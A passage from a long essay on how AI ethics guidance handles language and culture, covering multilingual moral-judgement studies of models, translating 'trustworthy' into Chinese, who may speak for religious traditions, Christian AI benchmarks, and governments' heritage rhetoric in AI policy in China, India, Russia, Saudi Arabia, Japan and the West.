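To find out why, Li and colleagues took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. They translated each set into the other language and told nine models to reason about both versions in English or in Chinese. Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of harsh verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.5 for changing the language of the story. Most models were more lenient in Chinese, but their ranking of moral concerns hardly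 changed.

Averages understate the instability because shifts toward harsher and more lenient verdicts can cancel out. Claude's average moved by less than 3 points, yet up to 19% of its verdicts flipped. Changing the language of the reasoning has the larger effect on averages, but the two changes flip roughly equal numbers of verdicts in most of the tests. The comparison is also complicated because the instruction to reason in Chinese described the model as a native speaker, so it may have been playing a role, and because its reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long.

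None of this shows whether a model's judgements move closer to those of a language's speakers when it uses their language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open models with judgements collected separately from speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. In one model examined more closely, utilitarian reasoning dominated in every language except Hindi. Weaker language skills may explain part of the gap, but a model that adopted local values along with the local language should have done much better in Arabic.

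A developer therefore can't consult Islamic ethics by writing the prompt in Arabic. She also can't assume that a principle tested in English will have the same effect in Arabic.

### Translating one principle

Suppose a company's constitution contains the sentence "The assistant should be trustworthy", and the company needs a Chinese version.

The team first writes down what the sentence requires without using the word. The assistant should get facts right, admit when it doesn't know, keep confidences, and not pretend to be something it isn't. Then they open a record for the term. Murphy, in *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, provides a good model, with columns for the Chinese term, its English translation and alternatives, the translator's notes, and the date of the last change. Here the record might contain:

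| Candidate | Rough meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| *kekao* | reliable | Also describes a good car; leaves out honesty |
| *kexin* | credible, can be trusted | May call official standards to mind |
| *chengxin* | honest, true to one's word | Sounds like the virtue of a person or a merchant |
| *zhide xinren* | deserves trust | May suggest handing over responsibility |

The last note draws on *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, in which Xiao quotes a Chinese dictionary that defines *xinren* as believing in someone enough to entrust them with responsibilities.

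Two translators work separately, and a third person, who hasn't seen the original, translates both versions back into English. If the first translator chose *kekao*, it will probably come back as "reliable", and the team can see that the sense of honesty has been lost. If the second chose *kexin*, it will probably come back as "trustworthy". This is weak evidence that the two words mean the same thing, because dictionaries pair them and back-translation doesn't reveal differences that every translator has learned to overlook.

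The team also needs reviewers who use these words in daily life, such as a nurse, a shopkeeper and a student, along with a scholar of Confucianism. None of them sees the English. The team asks them to judge cases, which reveals more than asking whether the translated sentence sounds natural. In one case, an assistant has reminded an old man to take his pills for a year without a mistake. It calls itself his friend, but it also sends a pharmacy chain what he tells it. The reviewers decide whether the assistant is *kekao* (reliable) and whether it is *chengxin* (honest and trustworthy). If most say it is *kekao* but not *chengxin*, the team knows that only *chengxin* would rule out this behavior.

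The dilemmas need adapting too. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, point out that a direct translation can leave a Korean reader with a dilemma set at Thanksgiving. They had a model adapt 345 English dilemmas to five other languages, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean company. Native speakers then corrected the adaptations against a checklist and helped decide which dilemmas to drop as irrelevant. Adaptation can also introduce errors. An illustration in the same paper attributes a model's choice of contractarianism in Korean to Confucian values, but that theory comes from Thomas Hobbes and his successors.

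In the invented case, the team may decide that no single word is enough and write that the assistant should be *kekao* and should not misrepresent itself. English readers need the second clause as much as Chinese readers do, so the team adds it to the original. They record the date and any reviewer who disagreed. Then they run the cases through the model in both languages, varying the language of the reasoning as Li and colleagues did, and read the individual verdicts as well as the averages.

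### The charge of exoticism

Some people object that calling a word untranslatable makes a foreign tradition seem mysterious, even though a word like *ubuntu* is ordinary to isiZulu speakers. An author who leaves *ren* in italics but translates Aristotle's *eudaimonia* as "happiness" makes Confucius look stranger than Aristotle, though the Greek word is hardly easier to translate. Calling a word untranslatable can also protect a teaching from criticism, because its defenders can dismiss outsiders' objections to a ruling based on *maslaha* by saying that outsiders can't understand the term.

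Wood, who helped edit the English edition of Cassin's dictionary, dislikes the word "untranslatable". The Common Reader's *Mind The Gap* reports his view that there is always some way to communicate an idea in another language, even if the translator has a nagging feeling of having missed something. The American Translators Association likewise treats translatability as a matter of degree.

The objection is reasonable when people apply the label only to foreign words. Wood's example of "fair" suggests a remedy, since it shows that English has untranslatable words too. Anyone who calls a term untranslatable should also be able to describe a case where the best available translation would lead to the wrong judgement, as "public interest" does with the loan scheme. If nobody can, the developer should use the English word.

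## Deciding who may speak for a tradition

When a company asks a nurse and a scholar of Confucianism to review a Chinese translation, it is deciding whose judgement counts. That decision matters more when the company writes "Muslims believe" or "the Hindu view is" in a model's guidance, because a few advisers then speak for hundreds of millions of people who have never heard of them.

### Four grounds for speaking

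In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several ideas that people confuse when they call someone a representative. Authorisation means that people entitled to do so have given the speaker the right to act for them. Accountability means that the speaker must answer to the people represented afterwards. Resemblance means that the speaker is like those people, as when John Adams wanted a legislature to be a miniature portrait of the people. Pitkin also discussed Edmund Burke's view that representatives should be people of superior wisdom, which makes expertise the basis for speaking on others' behalf.

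Take an imam in Leicester. His mosque's committee appointed him and can dismiss him, he shares a background with most of his congregation, and he has studied Hanafi law for ten years. These are all good reasons to ask him about his mosque, and his studies are a good reason to ask him about Hanafi law anywhere. But nobody in Jakarta appointed him or can dismiss him, and most Indonesian Muslims follow the Shafi'i school.

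Pitkin thought each ground incomplete. Authorisation and accountability cover how a speaker's mandate begins and ends, but not what the speaker should do in between. Resemblance depends on a speaker's characteristics, but people can be held responsible only for their actions. Someone who acts on expertise alone, like a doctor treating an infant, doesn't consult the people they act for and so isn't representing them. She argued that representing people means acting in their interest while staying responsive to them.

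The philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether even a well-informed and well-meaning person should speak for others. *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in Montreal, Native writers asked her to "move over", because her books were getting in the way of their own. Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what listeners take a claim to mean and whether they believe it. She also argues that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often made the inequality worse.

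She wants people who speak for others to examine their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain answerable for it, and look at the effects of their words. She doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because that would leave some people unheard, and anyone who describes her own life also describes other people's.

Looking at effects is the hardest of these to apply to a tradition, because its members disagree about which effects are good. An Orthodox rabbi and a Reform rabbi could agree on how a sentence about women's prayer will influence readers and still disagree about whether to publish it. Chatbots add another problem, because when one writes "Hinduism teaches", the user can't tell whose position shaped the claim and so can't discount it accordingly.

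### Where authority lies

The Roman Catholic Church has gone unusually far in settling who may speak for it. Its teaching office, the magisterium, consists of the pope and the bishops in communion with him. Canon law also forbids any enterprise to call itself "Catholic" without the consent of the competent church authority.

Sunni Islam and Judaism have scholars but no single head. A mufti, a jurist qualified to give legal opinions, answers a question with a fatwa. It doesn't generally bind anybody else, and a questioner who doubts it can ask another mufti. Still, a conference that King Abdullah II of Jordan convened in 2005 recognised eight schools of Islamic law, Sunni and non-Sunni, and more than 500 scholars and leaders eventually endorsed its conclusions. They mainly cover who counts as a Muslim and who may issue fatwas, so they would give a chatbot little help with a question about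 mortgages. Israel's chief rabbis have legal power over Jewish marriage in Israel, but a Reform Jew in Chicago would ask her own rabbi. In both religions, a developer needs to know which school or community a scholar belongs to before using the scholar's answer.

People disagree about what belongs to the Hindu, Buddhist and ubuntu traditions, so a developer can hardly list candidates to speak for them without taking sides. Followers of the Swaminarayan movement once told India's Supreme Court that they weren't Hindus, and that a law opening Hindu temples to Dalits therefore didn't apply to their temples. In 1966 the court ruled that they were Hindus. In 1956, B. R. Ambedkar led hundreds of thousands of Dalits into Buddhism, but he reinterpreted it so thoroughly that some Buddhists doubt his version is still Buddhism. A panel without his followers would exclude most of India's Buddhists. The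 Dalai Lama, whom a Western company might well think of first, has no authority over monks in Thailand or Sri Lanka.

Ubuntu has no clergy, membership or canon, and Gade's interviewees disagreed even about who counts as a person. Elders, judges and philosophers all explain it. Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher, wrote one of the best-known academic accounts. He has expertise, but no one authorised him to speak for Ubuntu, and there seems to be no one with the standing to do so.

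### What an encyclical settles

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. The letter, about 40,000 words long, calls for AI to be "disarmed". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains this as freeing AI from the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. Leo also argues that nobody should impose algorithmic power from above, opaquely and unilaterally.

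A pope has a clearer mandate to speak for his tradition than most people who write about AI. Canon law asks Catholics for "religious submission of the intellect and will" to what he teaches on faith and morals, even when he isn't proclaiming it definitively. This is less than the assent they owe to dogma. In 1990, the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted that a theologian might have serious difficulties with such a teaching, but it wanted him to take them to the Church authorities rather than the press.

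The encyclical therefore settles what the Catholic Church now teaches about the matters it covers. A model's answer that the Church has no view on who should control AI would be wrong, no matter how many Catholics ignore the encyclical. The encyclical settles much less about particular cases. Two Catholics can agree that technical power gives nobody a right to govern but disagree about whether Anthropic violates that principle by writing Claude's constitution, or about whether a licensing law would help.

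It also can't settle what Catholics believe. Pope Paul VI upheld the ban on contraception in 1968, against the advice of most of his own commission, and large majorities of American Catholics now tell pollsters that contraception is morally acceptable. If a Catholic says she disagrees with an official teaching, the model shouldn't tell her she has stopped being a Catholic, because under canon law she hasn't.

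Only men can be bishops, so half the Church's members have no route to its teaching office. The Catholic columnist Phyllis Zagano raises a related problem in *A Catholic solution to gender bias in AI* (2026). She thinks commentators on the encyclical have overlooked that men do most of the programming and produced most of the data, and she concludes that AI's decisions are "essentially male". That goes further than her evidence, since models also learn from what women have written. But her complaint seems right about official religious texts, which in most traditions were overwhelmingly written by men. Two women professors helped present the encyclical, along with three cardinals and Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah. But appearing at the presentation gave no one authority to teach for the Church, and Olah's presence didn't mean the pope endorsed Claude.

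### What different speakers know

| Speaker | Knows well | May serve |
|---|---|---|
| Office-holder | Current official teaching and how the institution applies it | The institution's unity and reputation |
| Academic | Texts, history and the range of positions | A favoured theory, or the university's sponsors |
| Ordinary practitioner | How people handle everyday cases | The habits of one congregation or family |
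| Woman in a tradition led by men | What the rules require of women in practice | Reform, or the existing order |
| Minority member or dissenter | What the majority's account leaves out | One side of a live dispute |
| Diaspora member | How the tradition works in another society | The group's standing in the new country |
| Former member | What doubt and leaving cost | A need to justify leaving, or to warn others |

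A speaker with a stake in an issue can still be right about it. Gong (2026), an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for tests of whether AI portrays faiths accurately, without ranking them or trying to convert anyone. His church, which a Nicene definition of "Christian" excludes, would benefit from such tests, but the proposal is still a good one.

A leader's title can also suggest more authority than the office has. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) writes as president of the National Association of Evangelicals about joining a multifaith coalition in Rome and signing its statement on AI ethics. His signature is good evidence of his own position as president, but no one person can commit all evangelicals, because they have no bishop in common.

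People in the lower rows of the table often disagree with one another. In the mid-2000s, Hindu groups in the United States asked California to change how school textbooks described Hinduism, including the passages on caste and women. Dalit groups and many scholars objected. The Hindu parents knew how it felt when classmates mocked their children's religion, and the Dalits knew what the proposed changes would leave out. A developer who consulted only one side would have heard an honest but misleading account.

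Researchers have long argued about whether to trust former members' accounts of a religion. The sociologist Bryan Wilson considered them unreliable because people who leave tend to retell their past in a way that justifies leaving. But former members and relatives warned about Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana months before more than 900 people died there in 1978. Former members are often the best witnesses to what happens to people who leave, though they are poor judges of what the faith means to current members.

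### The AI Christian Benchmark

The Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics (apologetics is the defence of the faith) grades AI models on Christianity. It belongs to The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French edition of the center's latest report, scores 46 models on theological reliability, ethics, knowledge of the Bible and behaviour that encourages emotional attachment.

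Adding a Christian context to the questions raised the models' average ethics score from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5. For example, instead of asking whether adultery is wrong if the spouse fully consents, a user might ask whether this is wrong *in Christianity*. The models also did very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than humans. Evidently they know much more about Christianity than their default answers show.

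Chinese models beat Silicon Valley's on theology in 2025, but no longer do. Most models don't encourage users to go to church unless asked. Ethics scores varied enormously across the Ten Commandments, and Silicon Valley's models departed sharply from what Graham and Noble call Christian sexual ethics. GPT models stood out for encouraging emotional attachment. Graham and Noble say they don't expect secular companies to give Christian answers by default, but are interested in the size of the gap.

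The 3.9 is hard to interpret. A model could lose the remaining 1.1 points by getting Christianity wrong, or by giving the view of a church the graders don't belong to. This hardly matters for consensual adultery, on which nearly all churches agree, but it matters a lot for remarriage after divorce, which the Orthodox Church permits in some cases and the Catholic Church doesn't permit without an annulment. The Nicene Creed can't settle such questions because it contains no sexual ethics. Even sorting the scores by commandment requires a choice between churches. Catholics and Lutherans number the commandments differently from Reformed Christians, who count the ban on images separately and have often applied it to the icons that Orthodox Christians venerate.

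The first edition, The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* of 2025, had an explicit standard. Seven scholars graded seven AI platforms on seven popular questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "What is the gospel?" A score of 65 or more out of 100 broadly meant agreement with the Nicene Creed. A score of 80 or more meant an answer also reflected the gospel emphasis of the coalition's own documents and of historic Protestant confessions.

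Catholics, who are about half of the world's Christians, could probably score as high as Baptists on the question "Was Jesus a real person?" But Protestants and Catholics split in the sixteenth century partly over how God saves people, which affects how they answer "What is the gospel?" A faithful Catholic answer to that question that gave the sacraments their full role would apparently belong between 65 and 79 on that scale, below a faithful Protestant one.

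The choice of graders didn't correct this. The coalition called them diverse, and they included two women and specialists in several fields, but none had a listed post at a Catholic or Orthodox institution. The Gospel Coalition's *Foundation Documents* describes the network as a fellowship of evangelical churches "in the Reformed tradition", which is a narrower group than evangelicals as a whole. The Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood welcomed the coalition's confession for its unambiguous position on gender, but many Pentecostal churches ordain women.

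The scores also mixed accuracy with persuasion. The graders found Gemini's answers fairly consistent with the creed, but complained that its hedging would probably not lead anyone toward the Christian faith, which is also true of an accurate encyclopedia article. Sorting models by their influence takes a good deal of judgement. The coalition's report classed three platforms as steering readers away from Christianity and two as giving all sides, while a presentation of the same project, G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), lists two in the first group and three in the second.

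The coalition could reply that a confession states what Christianity is, not what Christians think on average. A church can reasonably believe this, and the Catholic Church believes it about its own teaching. But then "Christian" in the benchmark's title is a claim about religious truth, and a developer would be wrong to read it as a claim to represent two billion people. Evangelicals have objected to similar claims from other evangelicals. When some groups began using the Nashville Statement, a 2017 declaration on sexuality, to judge other people's orthodoxy, writers in Christianity Today called this premature.

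A simple test is to replace "Christian" with "Reformed evangelical" and see which findings a Catholic or Orthodox reader would still accept. She could accept the results on Bible knowledge and emotional attachment, and the finding that adding two words had a large effect. She would probably also accept much of the criticism on sexual ethics, since her own church officially rejects adultery and sex before marriage. A member of a Protestant church that marries same-sex couples might not accept it. She should trust the ranking of models by theological reliability least. One network's standard can therefore represent "Christian" views on questions where the churches agree, and the report would be more useful if it marked those questions.

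The Gospel Coalition's own *My Manifesto on AI and Religion* proposes that leading scholars of each religion supply its uncontested core, and that models answer basic questions from within the relevant tradition but summarise the various views wherever members disagree. Under this rule, the benchmark would take credit away from any model that gave only the Reformed answer on a disputed point. The rule doesn't settle who picks the leading scholars, or which religion's answer models should give to "Who is Jesus?", a question that Muslims also ask.

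Other groups use other standards. *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era* (Bierzyński, 2026), by a Polish priest and diocesan official, measures how well chatbots conform to premarital teaching. TrueCatholic (2026) put 50 questions to several models and to its own product, which runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 2,700-line doctrinal charter. That model scored 2.56 out of 5 without the charter and 5 with it. TrueCatholic discloses that it also made the test, and a perfect score doesn't show that the charter represents Catholics.

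The AllFaith Benchmark draws on a broader group than seven scholars from one wing of Protestantism. CEFE-AI, the consortium that built it, comes from four American universities, one Baptist, one Latter-day Saint, one Catholic and one Jewish. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the consortium also asked 1,125 American adults when they would expect religion to appear in an answer. CEFE-AI (2026) invites believers to help write questions about their own faith. Still, the name "AllFaith" overstates the consortium's range, since none of its universities is Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist.

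### Speakers without institutions

Requiring every speaker to have a mandate favours traditions with formal institutions, and it would exclude every woman from speaking for Catholicism. Haitian Vodou has priests and priestesses who lead their own houses, but no head who could authorise a delegate. A company that waited for an authorised Vodou representative would never find one, and its model would go on repeating the portrayals of Vodou found in missionary accounts and horror films. Butler, whose work the Social Science Research Council summarises, wants people to develop spiritual AI for traditions like Vodou collaboratively.

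This objection is decisive against letting only mandated people speak, but much weaker against requiring that people's claims match their mandates. A priestess in Port-au-Prince can describe what her house does without anyone's permission, but her word alone can't establish what Vodou forbids. A cardinal can state the Church's teaching on contraception, but he needs other witnesses to establish how that teaching affects married women.

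When each claim is limited to what its speaker has a mandate to represent, "one priestess's account" sounds weaker than "the Church teaches", and engineers may give it less weight. It helps to label the cardinal's statement just as precisely, and to give the most weight on any question to the people who know most about it. Paying the priestess also matters, because she is giving up a day's work while the cardinal's staff draw salaries. These steps won't produce a single Vodou position if ten houses give different answers, and in that case the model should report the differences.

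### Choosing speakers and declaring their limits

Suppose a developer is writing guidance for a chatbot that Hindus may ask about marrying someone of another caste. She should first list the claims she hopes to include, because she will need a different kind of speaker for each. She needs an office-holder of a sect for the claim that its leaders permit such marriages, a scholar for the claim that Hindu law books disapprove of them, and couples and parents for the claim that couples often lose contact with their parents. Nobody has a mandate to speak for all Hindus, so she should drop a claim like "Hindus believe caste doesn't matter" or replace it with survey results.

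Next she lists the people a mistake would harm, including Dalit women, couples who fear violence from relatives, and parents. She looks for speakers through at least two unconnected routes, such as a temple association and a legal aid group, because people recommend their friends. One participant in Anthropic's meetings came through a friend of a friend, according to Scientific American. She also asks each speaker to name a well-informed person who would disagree, and invites some of those people.

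Before the work begins, every speaker answers the same questions about who chose them, who could replace them and who pays them. The questions also cover which school, region, caste or generation they know best and what they should not be asked about. The speakers then read the draft and correct what it attributes to them. If two of them still disagree, the developer records both positions rather than favoring the speaker with the more impressive title.

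Finally, she publishes a short declaration with the guidance. It might read:

> Nine people advised us between January and April: two priests from one Vaishnava sect in Gujarat, a historian of Hindu law, three people who married across caste, one mother who opposed such a marriage, and two Dalit lawyers. The priests spoke for their sect with its leaders' permission, and the others spoke for themselves. Nobody spoke for Hindus in general, and we consulted no one from Nepal, Bali or the Caribbean. One priest rejects our paragraph on family pressure, and his reasons appear below it. We paid everyone the same daily rate. We will review this guidance in two years, or sooner if an adviser withdraws.

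## Judging governments' appeals to national heritage

Governments also claim to speak for traditions, and unlike a priestess or a professor, they can make their interpretations law. Heritage rhetoric is a government's appeal to national or civilizational tradition to justify its AI policy. A government can have the right to make a rule and still misdescribe the tradition it cites, so a developer may have to obey a policy that is poor evidence of what Confucians, Hindus or Muslims believe.

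### What a state gains

A government can make a new rule look legitimate to its own citizens by appealing to an old tradition. Voters will probably call it censorship if a minister bans certain chatbot answers because they embarrass his party. But if he says the answers dishonour the nation's ancestors, his opponents have to challenge that appeal to tradition as well as the ban.

Governments can also invoke tradition to deflect outside criticism, as the leaders of Singapore and Malaysia did with "Asian values" in the 1990s. This defence relies on the East–West binary and makes free speech look like a foreign custom. Officials can use it against critics at home too, by dismissing them as westernised.

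Governments use heritage to promote their countries abroad. Few countries can outspend American companies on computing, but a country can offer its neighbours a model built for their language and religion, or host a memorable summit.

A government can benefit from a belief and still hold it, so a self-interested motive is little evidence of insincerity. It is more useful to trace the phrase a government uses and find out what rule or budget comes with it.

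### China's missing clause

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as a move beyond content control toward addiction and other psychological harms. One clause would have required companies to train on data "consistent with socialist core values and reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

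The final version, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other agencies issued in April, kept the reference to socialist core values but dropped the one to traditional culture. Geopolitechs had warned that companies would struggle to turn the dropped clause into concrete compliance measures, which may be why the drafters removed it. But the standard they kept for companies is hardly more precise. The "socialist core values" are the Communist Party's own list of twelve terms, announced in 2012, which includes patriotism, harmony and friendship.

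According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that violates that standard and refuses to correct the violation risks a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan (about $1,500–15,000) and an order to stop the service. Heritage remains in the rules only as encouragement. One article expresses hope that companion services will seek the good, and another encourages companies to use them to spread culture.

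China's earlier ethics documents, which have no such penalties, use more classical vocabulary. Di Toro finds an implicit reference to Mencius in a 2019 report that calls for directing AI toward *shan*, or goodness. She also connects the phrase "human–computer harmony and friendliness" in a 2021 text with the *Analects*, where the noble person harmonizes with others without conforming to them.

A more recent source for "harmony" is the "harmonious society" that Hu Jintao promoted as president from 2004. Chinese internet users were soon joking that deleted posts had been "harmonised". Confucius, who distinguished harmony from conformity, might have recognised their point, because deleting disagreement produces conformity.

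### India's altered slogan

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's closing declaration opens with the phrase *sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya* ("Welfare for all, Happiness of all") but doesn't give a source for it.

A very similar phrase appears in early Buddhist scripture. In the *Bahujanahitasuttaṃ*, which Pariyatti publishes in Pali and English, the Buddha describes three kinds of people who arise "for the well-being of many, for the happiness of many". In the 1980s, the politician Kanshi Ram used the word for "many people", *bahujan*, to unite Dalits, tribal peoples, lower castes and religious minorities against upper-caste dominance. He founded the Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP), which took the Buddha's phrase as its slogan.

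ThePrint's *BSP's 'Sarvajan' slogan has been usurped by BJP. Mayawati should worry* reports that the BSP needed upper-caste votes, so it replaced *bahujan*, "many", with *sarvajan*, "all people", and won the 2007 election in Uttar Pradesh outright. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), whose core supporters were upper-caste Hindus, later adopted the new wording. In 2024 the BSP went back to *bahujan*, which Rediff's *Will a motto tweak to 'bahujan' help BSP regain lost ground?* (2024) interpreted as a return to the party's roots.

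The summit therefore used the version that leaves out Kanshi Ram's point that a minority had kept down a majority. He had also appropriated the phrase, since the Buddha wasn't using it to describe an electoral coalition. But a model that describes the slogan as "ancient Indian wisdom" would leave out both the Buddhists and the Dalits.

The declaration also cites *vasudhaiva kutumbakam*, "the world is one family", from a minor Upanishad. The same verse appears in the *Hitopadesha*, a collection of fables, where a jackal recites it to win the trust of a deer he hopes to eat. At the summit, the verse introduced a charter on access to AI resources, which the participants describe as "voluntary and non-binding".

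Eighty-seven countries endorsed the declaration, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The summit also brought major investment commitments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), but the declaration itself doesn't oblige anyone to spend money. The Sanskrit seems to have served mainly as branding. The organisers also called the summit's seven themes "chakras" and explained in brackets that this meant pillars.

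### Russia and Saudi Arabia

Russia's government appeals to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists them, including patriotism, strong families, collectivism, mercy, human rights, and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The list mixes Orthodox, Soviet and constitutional language, so it is hard to say which tradition it comes from. Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference in November 2025 that Russia must not depend on other countries' language models, partly because such models can shape people's values. The phrase also has legal force in film regulation, where since March 2026 the authorities have been able to refuse a distribution certificate to a film that denies or discredits these traditional values.

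The Saudi government shapes AI more through money than through law. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025. Humain's chief executive called the chatbot sovereign AI that was "culturally authentic". It runs on ALLaM, a family of models that a Saudi government agency first developed. "Sovereign AI" is a recent phrase with no roots in Islam. The American chipmaker Nvidia, which had agreed in May 2025 to sell Humain 18,000 advanced chips, did much to popularise it.

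ALLaM's good results in quoting the Qur'an suggest that the Saudi spending has had some effect. But accurate quotation doesn't show whose version of Islam a model presents, or whether it is allowed to mention that a scholar disagrees with the king.

### The history of kyōsei

The Japanese word *kyōsei* means "living together". A Pure Land Buddhist priest, Shiio Benkyō, founded a movement under that name in 1922, and within a generation the army was using the word to ask civilians to die.

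Yamashita (2023) describes how the Japanese cabinet launched a campaign of "spiritual mobilization" in August 1937, soon after full-scale war with China began, and called on all Japanese to be ready to sacrifice themselves. The army ordered soldiers, officials and civilians in Okinawa, where American forces landed in 1945, to unite in *kyōsei kyōshi*, "living together and dying together", and even a blade of grass was supposed to be part of the fighting force.

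Aniya (2008) argues in *Compulsory Mass Suicide, the Battle of Okinawa, and Japan's Textbook Controversy* that this language helped create "a sense of solidarity about death". On the Kerama Islands, soldiers gave civilians hand grenades, and parents killed their children. Aniya also blames fear of the Americans and of the Japanese army, which treated anyone who accepted American protection as a spy. In *Military forced Okinawa mass suicides* (The Japan Times, 2007), the historian Hirofumi Hayashi said researchers agreed that the army had "forced and steered" civilians to their deaths.

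The idea of willing sacrifice outlived the war. An official military history described the dead as having given their lives for the country in a sacrificial spirit. In 2007 the education ministry told textbook publishers to revise statements that the army had coerced them. About 110,000 people protested in Okinawa, and the ministry partly backed down. (The Japanese word for "coercion" is also pronounced *kyōsei*, but it is a different word with different characters.)

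Fuse, in *What is Kyosei?*, explains that both left- and right-wing parties have adopted the word kyosei ("living together"), and distinguishes three modern versions of the idea. One protects conservative communities, one favours competition between individuals, and one starts from the needs of weaker groups. The word had once been used to urge people to merge with the state, but the philosopher Kohei Hanazaki used the third version to criticise the state and argue for the rights of the Ainu, an Indigenous people whose homeland Japan annexed in the nineteenth century.

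The critics did this by asking who lives with whom, and on whose terms. Wartime *kyōsei* united everyone as subjects of the emperor and made difference look like treason. Hanazaki's version makes sense only if the Ainu can remain different and still have equal standing. Postwar freedom of speech also helped, since nobody could have published that argument in 1944.

The state has since started using the word again. A national Ainu museum and park that opened in Hokkaido in 2020 has *kyōsei* in its official Japanese name. Some Ainu object that the government built them a museum without restoring their rights to land and fish, and in 2024 a court in Sapporo rejected one group's claim to catch salmon in its local river. Because a state's appropriation of a word can be reversed but the reversal may not last, a model's explanation of *kyōsei* should include who used the word and when. A developer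 who excluded the word because of its wartime use would also exclude Hanazaki's use of it.

### Three tests

One way to judge a government's appeal to heritage is to ask whether adherents who read the tradition differently from the government can say so without being punished. If they can't, outsiders can't know how many adherents accept the government's reading.

It also helps to look for a case in which the tradition stopped the state from doing something that it or most voters wanted. In 1995, for example, several judges relied partly on ubuntu when South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, which much of the public wanted to keep. Where there is no such case, an outsider can look for the passages that officials never quote. For example, a ministry's AI principles are unlikely to include Mencius's statement to a king that putting a tyrant to death was not regicide.

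The remaining test is whether minority traditions, and minority readings of the main one, appear in the policy. The four countries do rather badly overall:

| Country | May adherents dissent? | Has the tradition restrained the state? | Do minorities appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Scholars argue about Confucius, but police detained the law professor Xu Zhangrun in 2020 after he criticised Xi Jinping in essays full of classical allusions | No known case in AI policy; the culture clause disappeared | In the companion rules, only through bans on ethnic hatred and discrimination |
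| India | Yes, though at some risk | No known case; the summit's measures are voluntary | The slogan has Buddhist and Dalit roots, but the declaration mentions neither |
| Russia | A court fined the Orthodox priest Ioann Burdin in 2022 after an anti-war sermon | Mercy is on the list, with no visible effect on the war in Ukraine | The decree names Islam, Buddhism and Judaism, but Russia bans Jehovah's Witnesses |
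| Saudi Arabia | Prosecutors sought the death penalty for the preacher Salman al-Odah in 2018 | On paper, since the Qur'an ranks above other law, but the king appoints the senior scholars | Shia Muslims, perhaps a tenth of citizens, are the case to check |

India's result is the most mixed. The BSP can campaign on a rival version of the government's slogan, which no party could do in the other three countries. Yet on 14 April 2020, B. R. Ambedkar's birth anniversary, the BJP tweeted the "all people" slogan three times, and the Dalit scholar Anand Teltumbde surrendered to face charges under an anti-terrorism law. He denied the charges, and a court released him on bail in 2022 after finding no initial evidence of a terrorist act.

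Naming minorities is the easiest test to pass for show, as Russia's list of religions demonstrates. Restraint is the hardest to fake, because the government has to give up something it wants. It is also easy to miss. A minister who quietly drops a plan because it offends his idea of Confucian duty leaves no record, so the lack of a known case doesn't prove that a tradition has never restrained a government.

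The tests don't reveal what officials privately believe. A censor may sincerely love the *Analects*. In the sense that matters to outsiders, a government uses a tradition sincerely when it accepts the tradition as a standard for its own conduct and lets other people apply it. The tests also don't show whether a policy is good. China's companion rules forbid companies to offer children virtual partners, which may be wise whether or not Confucius would have agreed.

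### Western governments

Western officials make the same kind of appeal. Di Toro quotes a 2020 European Commission paper on AI "based on European rules and values" and a 2022 American document that calls for technology to "reinforce our highest values". She thinks Western governments sound more assertive than China when they propose values for the whole world.

The European Union does well on dissent and restraint. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations, and some of its bans, including the one on social scoring, apply to public authorities. However, the Act exempts military and national security uses. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the Union's own law on storing telephone and internet records because it violated fundamental rights. Calling fundamental rights "European" adds little, because they would bind governments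 just as firmly without the label.

Europe does less well on minorities. The same court has allowed employers to ban headscarves under general neutrality rules, which many Muslim women don't experience as neutral. Kant thought enlightenment required the freedom to argue in public, so a government that praises the Enlightenment but prosecutes peaceful critics fails to meet a standard set by the tradition it praises.

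The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for open models "founded on American values". An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. Many Americans consider inclusion an American value, and they can say so in court and at elections, so the appeal to American values passes the test of dissent. But the order mainly restricts the government's suppliers, and one administration's definition of neutrality is a poor guide to what Americans believe.

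American politicians also speak of "Judeo-Christian" values. The phrase became popular in the 1930s and 1940s, largely among people who wanted to include Jews and oppose fascism. Some politicians now use it to exclude Muslims, so its history is roughly the reverse of that of *kyōsei*.

### The claim of elected governments

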